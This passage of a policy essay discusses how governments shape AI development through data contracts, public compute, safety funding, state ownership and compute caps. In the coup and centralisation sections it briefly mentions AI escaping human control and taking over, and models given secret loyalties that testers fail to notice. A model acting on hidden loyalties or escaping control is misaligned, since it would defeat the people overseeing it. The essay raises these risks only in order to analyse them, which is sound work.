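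Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts led firms to develop "significantly and substantially more commercial AI software". In an earlier version of the study (Beraja et al., 2021), they found that firms with more government data also produced more software for the government. A firm can use the same data for both kinds of software, so developing one makes the other cheaper to develop.

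The study is good evidence that a government can speed up a branch of AI without choosing any research projects. But it covers only one industry, and the number of programs a firm releases is a poor measure of their quality. The result may not apply to language models, which learn mostly from text that companies can collect themselves. Scientific measurements and medical records are more promising, since governments hold a lot of this data and companies cannot easily get it.

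The benefit also depended on a state that watches its citizens closely. Beraja and colleagues (2020) argue that China's interest in surveillance aligns with promoting AI innovation, possibly at the expense of privacy. A company that depends on police data has good reason to hire facial-recognition specialists, and fewer of its researchers will work on problems for which the police have no useful data. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same economists and Andrew Kao, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. A policy can therefore succeed as industrial policy and still push research in a direction that many people would reject.

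### Public computers in Europe and Britain

European governments rely more on shared supercomputers. EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union, member states and companies, buys them and gives researchers and small firms time on them. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Llama 3.1, JUPITER could have trained that model in about six and a half weeks if nobody else had used it. But many projects share the machine, and frontier developers now use much larger ones.

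In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission also aims to spend about €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programmes.

Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 chips. By the same calculation, training Llama 3.1 on it would take nearly seven months. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

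Public computers of this size cannot redirect frontier AI research, but they can let university researchers study large models without a company's permission. This matters most for research that might embarrass the company. The computers' effect on the direction of research depends on the committees that allocate computing time. A committee that judges proposals only by scientific merit spreads computing power more widely but hardly changes what people study.

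### Paying for protection first

A government could use the same tools to favour research that makes AI safer over research that makes it more capable. Safety research includes alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

Britain has steered research towards AI safety more deliberately than most countries. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute and several partners announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that also offers researchers computing power. ARIA, a British agency for risky research, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to have an AI system produce mathematical proofs that another system's actions would stay within set limits. The US National Science Foundation began a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, and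 the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended research on interpretability and control. But IFP's summary of the Genesis challenges, which range from fusion to old nuclear records, includes no work on making AI itself safe.

These sums are small. The Alignment Project's initial fund was about a fifteenth of the price of Isambard-AI. More money would not immediately produce proportionally more safety, because Myers's results suggest that scientists are expensive to redirect and few already work in the field. Public money could also replace what companies would have spent anyway.

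Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. The method then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A funder who wanted to avoid this could favour research with less commercial use, such as tests for deception, but could not predict every use.

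Bostrom proposed a broader version of the same idea in 2002 called differential technological development, in which society speeds up protective technologies and slows down dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a similar case in 2023 and put most of the emphasis on defence. If a new weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve, people will be exposed for two years. Speeding up the defence by two years closes the gap without delaying the weapon. The approach appeals to people who doubt that rival countries would agree to slow down.

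Encryption, which keeps messages and payments private, is one example. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose encryption methods that future quantum computers could not break. Other researchers spent years trying to break the proposed methods, and NIST published the first standards in 2024, before quantum computers could break existing encryption. But many organisations had not switched by December 2026, when AI gave them a new reason to hurry.

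### Asking researchers to stop

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found that their unreleased models could discover weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption. They reported their findings to the government. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026), the companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, urged a faster move to the new standards.

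A day later, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any future work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company had agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

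In their statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her article, also have an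 interest in continuing the research. The NSA has an interest too, because it breaks codes and would benefit from seeing new attacks first.

A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to weigh these arguments. Let x be the number of years a secret must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. A secret is exposed if

x + y > z

because an eavesdropper can record a message now and decode it later. A hospital that needs three years to switch, and whose records must stay private for ten, is safe only if nobody breaks the old encryption within 13 years. A one-year pause adds at most one year to z, and adds nothing if someone else finds the attack in the meantime. Faster replacement reduces y whatever other countries do.

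History suggests that secrecy can gain some time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly invented a version of RSA encryption in 1973, four years before three researchers at MIT invented it independently. Four years would be very useful to organisations replacing their encryption today, but Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, which suggests that a third developer may soon do the same. A short pause in developing attacks, tied to a deadline for replacing the old encryption, is therefore easier to defend than an open-ended one.

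VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name any, but if he is right, the government's review of new models is less voluntary than its published terms suggest. The secrecy is itself a problem, because outside scientists cannot challenge a decision they do not know about, and a company that disagrees may be reluctant to say so publicly.

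Pausing research on one topic also has a limited effect when general-purpose models do the research. The models found these weaknesses because they had become good at mathematics, and developers will keep improving that skill for other reasons. The NSA can ask a company not to use its models to study encryption, but the next model will probably be better at breaking it anyway.

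## Should the state build or own the most advanced AI?

According to press reports, the National Security Agency had to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for a pause in research on breaking encryption. If the government owned the models, it could order one. Some people want the state to have that power because they regard advanced AI as a weapon. Others mainly want to take that power away from a few billionaires. The two groups have proposed quite different arrangements.

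| Design | Who would own the AI | Who would decide what to build |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | The state, or companies under contract to it | Officials |
| Public ownership | The public and private investors | Company boards, with public votes |
| Gradual control | Private investors | Companies, until officials object |
| International project | Several states together | A council of governments |

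### A secret national project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version of a national project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort to build superintelligence. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would probably work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. No merger had happened by December 2026, but his forecast extends through 2028.

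Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that the state will build or own the most advanced AI, but he also considers this the only sane option. He doubts that a start-up can stop Chinese spies from stealing its models. He also expects this AI to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he does not want a chief executive to command it. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he barely considers a pause in AI development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

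Few technologies with military uses have followed the path he predicts. Modern armies depend on jet engines and computers, but private companies make them, and governments mainly keep secret the last steps in turning them into weapons. A government could treat AI the same way and classify only the military applications. That would work less well if the general-purpose model is itself dangerous, as the recent discoveries about encryption suggest it can be.

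The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, recommends a programme for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress would authorise long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. The plan includes no safety conditions. The commission calls it "Manhattan Project-like", but does not propose merging the companies or keeping the work secret, so it looks more like Vannevar Bush's wartime research contracts than like Los Alamos.

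American officials have also used the Manhattan Project's name more than they have copied its design. In early 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). The Genesis Mission that followed did not interfere with the companies' own plans.

### Half the shares

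In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. According to its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-off 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5% would then come to $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

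Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, and no more than four could belong to the same party. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one without support from other shareholders.

Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down", but the dividend would discourage this. Everyone's cheque would depend on the value of AI companies, and the commissioners would have a duty to keep the fund solvent as well as to protect public safety. If they voted to hold back a profitable model, they would reduce everyone's payments.

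Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no other official cosponsors in June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, as they do until January 2027. But the idea of public shares has support on both sides. President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, without explaining how large the stakes would be or how the government would use them.

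The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not own. His best point is that outsiders cannot tell whether AI researchers who warn of extinction are describing a real danger or helping to sell shares. He is less convincing when he treats a draft bill that Anthropic supports as permission to kill up to 50 people. Under the bill, regulators would block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This threshold does not make smaller harms legal, and companies would presumably still have to answer for them in court.

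### Control without ownership

A government can gain much of an owner's power over a company without buying shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that American control will grow in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and data centres, then attach conditions to large training runs and risky releases. Later, they would bring the companies into classified work and direct some of their computing power. They would seriously consider seizing the companies only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

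The main emergency power is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. The president can also use it to collect information about industries that matter to national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

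Taking over a company is much harder. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At Sanders's valuation, half of the AI industry would cost $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year. Sanders avoids this payment by calling the transfer a tax, but the companies would challenge that in court.

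The Trump administration has used less formal pressure. In early 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's bans on military customers using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Later the government told Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to a new model, Fable 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned of the problem, which Anthropic considered limited. Officials gave no public evidence. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic, its cloud provider, the intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the procedure.

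This sort of control is easier to reverse than nationalisation, and the companies continue to compete. But no law defines its limits, and a company has little chance to challenge evidence it has not seen.

### An international laboratory

People who propose a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share machines that few of them could have afforded alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members of an AI project could also share machines, but they could hardly publish everything if they feared theft or misuse.

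The proposals also differ in what they would forbid elsewhere. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The same year, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested a network of laboratories in several countries, partly to avoid relying on a single one.

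Aschenbrenner would admit only democracies to the project at first. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. But in 1946 Congress barred sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which then had to build its own bomb. That should worry America's allies, and any that joined an American AI project would be wise to insist on having some of the chips, or a copy of the model, on their own territory.

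### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research non-profit Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare a single project with several. They consider either merging the Western companies or closing all but the leader, and examine racing, the lead over China, security and the concentration of power.

Merging the companies would end the race between them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to two could eliminate the risk of disaster. Forethought expects a smaller benefit, because teams inside one project would still compete and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competitors also have reasons to expose each other's faults and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

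A state project's effect on the race with China depends on the American lead, because a country that is far ahead has time to stop and test its models. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is 24 months from a dangerous level of AI and China is 30 months away. If pooling all the chips cut the American time by a quarter, the United States would get there in 18 months and its lead would double from six months to twelve. But if China merged its own companies and also cut its time by a quarter, it would get there in 22.5 months, and the American lead would shrink to 4.5 months.

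Forethought gives other reasons why the lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas. China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the government had presented the project to voters as a race against China, stopping to use its lead might be politically difficult.

Security here means protecting a model's weights (its parameters), since anyone who copies them has the model. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of losing its weights to spies, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project with the same defences would be safer unless being a more valuable target more than quadrupled its risk. Forethought expects thieves to try harder and earlier to steal from a single project, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought also thinks the government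 could secure several companies. Critics reply that spies need only steal from the company with the weakest security, although that company may not have a model worth stealing.

Forethought argues against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would control all the most advanced AI in the West and work closely with the president. It would have no competitor with the skills to notice wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone else. The government could promise access and oversight, but it could break those promises more easily than it could get rid of a competitor.

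Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but stress that they are very unsure. Their answer depends partly on their estimate that the risk of AI escaping human control and taking over is below 10%. Suppose merging the companies removed a tenth of that risk but added two percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the risk of AI takeover at 10% would oppose the merger, because it would remove one point of risk and add two. Someone who put it at 50% would support the merger, because it would remove five points and add two.

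Several critics do assume a higher risk. One compares each independent AGI project to a draw from an urn in which some of the balls are disasters. If each draw had a 5% chance of disaster, five draws would have a 23% chance of at least one. This comparison overstates the benefit of merging the projects if all the companies use similar methods, because a flaw in those methods would also affect the merged project.

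Another critic expects centralisation to slow progress greatly, which some people would welcome. The critic's evidence is fusion power. Researchers tried many designs in the 1960s, but then one type of reactor, the tokamak, received most of the funding for decades, and progress slowed. The critic does not count the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it. But fusion may have been too difficult before better magnets and electronics arrived, in which case centralisation was a result of slow progress rather than its cause.

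Even if the critic is right about fusion, a merger would be a poor way to slow AI down. It would give all the country's chips to people with orders to go faster, who would work hard to remove the delays. A government that wants companies to slow down can limit them directly without giving anyone a monopoly.

Aschenbrenner and others think a single AGI project is inevitable. Forethought disagrees, noting that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. It also suggests designs between a single project and fully independent ones. A central project could train and test the basic models, which several companies could then adapt and sell. Or the companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

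### Would rivals attack it?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) also oppose a national project, but because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. In a passage that Nolan quotes, they write that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

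Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm even nuclear powers. Other countries could not trust its promise to behave well, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore rather hack or bomb its data centres than let it finish building the system. If every government understands this, none will make an open bid for sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

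Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the analogy fails. Nobody can mistake a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, so China might never find the right moment to act. Data centres could become harder to find, and owners could rebuild them after an attack. The attack would also be extremely dangerous for the attacker, since a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires.

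Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage works differently from nuclear retaliation. The attacker strikes before the project succeeds, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, and can remain anonymous. They also offer a fairly clear threshold, the start of fully automated recursive self-improvement. They think most estimates would then leave rivals months or years to react.

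They have more trouble with an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. A country that stops its project loses it, and so does a country whose project rivals destroy, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Let V be the value of winning, q the chance that sabotage succeeds and c any further damage from the attack. Leaving aside the cost of the project itself, carrying on is better than stopping whenever

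(1 − q) × V > q × c

If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, the threat deters only if the loss from being sabotaged (c) is more than a quarter of the value of winning (V). Losing a data centre would hardly be that large a loss if winning meant world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would therefore advance more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, and warns that if projects became immune to hacking, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles. *Refining MAIM*, an assessment by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that such enforcement depends on whether there is a stage of development that rivals can detect and interrupt in time.

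Hendrycks and colleagues are more persuasive about the risk of provoking China than about deterrence. China need not be certain of success to consider an attack, and a mistaken attack could start a war. A private company that automated its research might alarm China just as much, so state ownership is not itself the danger. But a government programme openly racing to AGI would be hard to present as ordinary business, and it would concentrate the country's whole effort in one organisation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose deterring conflict over AI by making the industry more resilient. Several companies with data centres in many places would probably survive an attack better than one project.

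### How many people have to agree?

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than any person at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

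A plot is harder to carry out when it needs more people. Suppose a single refusal is enough to stop it, and each person independently has a 95% chance of going along. The chance that nobody refuses is 60% with ten people and 0.6% with 100. In reality, people watch what others do, so refusals spread, and a large staff is an even better safeguard once the first few object.

A state project would make all three routes easier. The president would already command the armed forces, and nobody outside the project would have comparable AI or enough expertise to find a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is impossible if there is only one supplier.

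But companies could also use these routes. *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters. Aschenbrenner believes that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. He would rather trust the courts, the constitution and "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" than the boards of AI companies, which he says failed their first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Sanders criticizes AI company leaders from the left in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), arguing that a few billionaires are deciding humanity's future with almost no democratic input.

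Private ownership is no protection in itself, because one company with a large enough lead could be as dangerous as a state project. But AI could also remove a safeguard within the state, the general who refuses an illegal order, and a court's judgment has no effect unless officials enforce it. Aschenbrenner points out that Americans do not control nuclear weapons by letting many companies own them. However, AI could reduce the number of people a president needs in order to govern, which nuclear weapons never did.

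A company that wanted to seize power would still have to overcome its competitors and the state, whereas a government project would start with the state on its side. That is a good reason to keep AI companies separate from the government. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was not part of the government, but the same independence let unelected managers set limits on the armed forces. Congress could address both concerns by writing the limits into law.

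### Competence and liberty

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where Adam Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", opposes every form of state ownership, including small stakes. Much of its case is that officials will back the wrong firms and methods, for the reasons Hayek and Frey give, and that companies will spend their energy on pleasing politicians. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American air fares and routes. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

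In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen opposed a pause in AI development, arguing that nobody can foresee where a technology this important will lead and that holding back would let China get ahead. If he is right about foresight, officials and companies are both badly placed to direct AI, and nobody has good reason to be confident that going ahead is safe.

R Street also objects on grounds of liberty, because a government that owned part of an AI company could influence the output of the company's models. The Trump administration has already used a special stake in US Steel to keep a plant in Illinois open, and R Street fears that officials would use similar leverage over political speech. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* (2026) warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, because a government that had to punish a company as its regulator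 would lose money as its shareholder.

Some of these points belong under both headings, since favouritism wastes money and also lets officials punish their critics. But the two kinds of objection apply in different circumstances. A state that is bad at building AI will mostly waste money and time, which someone who wants AI to slow down might accept. The threat to liberty is much greater if the state is good at it. The American government built the atomic bomb and put people on the Moon, so nobody should count on incompetence as a safeguard.

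R Street prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Taxes could raise much of the money that Sanders wants to share, without giving officials a vote on what models may output. But taxes would not give the public the power to slow AI down, which would require a limit that binds every developer, whoever owns the company.

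## How would a limit on compute work?

A limit that binds every developer must be based on something officials can measure. Most proposals use compute, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Ideally the limit would be based on how dangerous a model is, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### The case for counting chips

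Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but they think compute is easier to govern than any of these because governments can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few companies produce it.

The largest computing sites are the easiest to detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a site with 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

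A manufacturer can deny someone compute by refusing to sell them chips, and a cloud company can do so by closing their account. Officials can also count chips and operations, so they can set the same limit for every company.

The supply chain also depends on a few companies besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Scher and colleagues write that two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that inspectors could use that memory to tell an AI chip from a phone chip. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the dependence on this supply chain "a significant source of leverage" for efforts to hold AI back. The leverage may not last, because China is building its own supply chain.

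Sastry and colleagues also warn that careless rules could invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. Compute is a crude measure of danger, because training a model to forecast the weather may take as many operations as training one to write malware.

### Thresholds and caps

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties for developers but does not limit how much compute they may use for training. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to smaller models that it considers just as risky.

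California's disclosure law, SB 53, works in much the same way above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the California Assembly's analysis of it describes a "light-touch approach". A new bill, AB 1, would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and put evaluators inside the companies, as the blogger Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* (2026). It would still allow training above the new threshold.

A cap works more like the 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear weapons tests of more than 150 kilotons. Neither country could make a larger test legal by filing paperwork.

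Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people who want to pace AI have not settled what pacing would involve. The main proposals restrict quite different things:

| Design | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | The size of the run | The number of runs |
| Cap on a country's chips | How fast the whole country can compute | What people do with the chips |
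| Research-compute cap | The compute a developer uses to improve its AI | Sales to customers and safety work |
| Deployment lag | Which models may help with AI research | Training new models and selling them |

### A cap on each training run

Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. To see how strict that is, suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of an H100, and that training makes use of 40% of this. These inputs are illustrative. In one day the chip gets through

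10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

so it would take about 29,000 days to reach 10²⁴. A thousand chips would need a month, and 100,000 chips about seven hours. Llama 3.1, from 2024, took 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow.

The draft treaty has stricter rules for larger runs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it in advance |
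| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

For a training run in the middle range, the developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. A French university that wanted to train a modest language model would therefore need consent from the United States and China. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, but either country could veto them.

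The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people had already downloaded many of them. A treaty could forbid the owners of those copies from training them much further, though it could not recall the copies.

Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models below that limit to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some room for better methods. They want to keep the limits until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

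A cap on the compute used in each run would not, by itself, stop a developer from doing more runs. With the compute for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could do a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP, find out which methods work best and use them to build a better model within the cap. The draft treaty partly addresses this by requiring approval for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

### A cap on a country's chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited most countries to buying the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips each over three years. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

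A limit on chips slows a country's computing but doesn't cap the size of the models the country can train. At the speed assumed above, 50,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A country with half as many chips could train the same models in twice the time, although it would have less compute left for experiments.

Scher and colleagues would limit chips as well as training. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to keep them at a site the government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the chips. Owners would need permission to move them, and would have to account for broken chips until inspectors certified their destruction.

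The companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models for customers. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track each one. But the United States and China could jointly limit yearly production to stop a country from stockpiling chips for a breakout, meaning a sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back.

The 16-chip figure follows from the training limits. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume that training makes better use of the chips and uses less precise numbers, which doubles an H100's speed. On either estimate, someone with an undeclared cluster would need years to break the limit.

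### Why the treaty also restricts research

That calculation holds only if methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen each year to a third of what it was the year before. If it kept falling at that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three years. By then they would be looking for single powerful computers in people's homes.

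Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. Another jump that large would undo roughly two years' worth of limits on training, with little warning.

The draft treaty would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, reward whistleblowers and check that approved training runs contained no unfamiliar methods. The treaty's supporters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The supporters would still allow work on specific uses such as self-driving cars.

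Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They make a sound argument that a cap on compute would weaken without such restrictions, but the approved list of techniques brings back the problem that Polanyi described. Officials would have to judge new methods before anyone had tried them at scale, and could easily reject one that made AI safer.

### A cap on research compute

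A research-compute cap is less drastic because the developer may continue to train larger models, but must use a smaller share of its compute to do so. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that uses about 66% of its compute to improve its AI and 19% to serve customers. Under the proposed cap, the first share would fall to 20%, and the share for customers could rise to 51%.

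The proposed definition of research compute is broad. It covers running experiments, preparing data, training better models and using AI agents to help with any of these. It also covers safety research that makes AI more capable. A narrower definition would let a company avoid the cap by relabelling its projects.

The effect of such a cut depends on how fast the company is adding chips. Suppose, again for illustration, that its total compute triples every year and that the government cuts the research share from 60% to 20%. The company then has a third of the research compute it would have had, which is exactly what it had a year earlier. In general, the setback in years is

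ln(old share / new share) / ln(yearly growth factor)

After the cut, research compute keeps tripling unless the government holds it at the new level. The table starts with 100 units of total compute.

| Years after the rule starts | Total compute | Research with no limit (60%) | Research at 20% | Research under a fixed cap of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 300 | 180 | 60 | 20 |
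| 2 | 900 | 540 | 180 | 20 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,620 | 540 | 20 |

After three years, the company with the 20% share has 27 times as much research compute as when the rule started, and is still only one year behind where it would have been without a limit. Under the fixed cap, it has 1/81 of the research compute it would have had without a limit.

Losing a year's worth of research compute does not necessarily set progress back by a year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that model is right, it matters a great deal whether a limit lowers the starting level of compute or slows its growth.

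The calculation also assumes that the company buys as many chips as before. To get three chips for research, it would need to buy five under the old share and fifteen under the new one. If it could not find customers for the other twelve, it would probably buy fewer, and its total compute would grow more slowly. But if demand were strong, the cap would give it another reason to expand.

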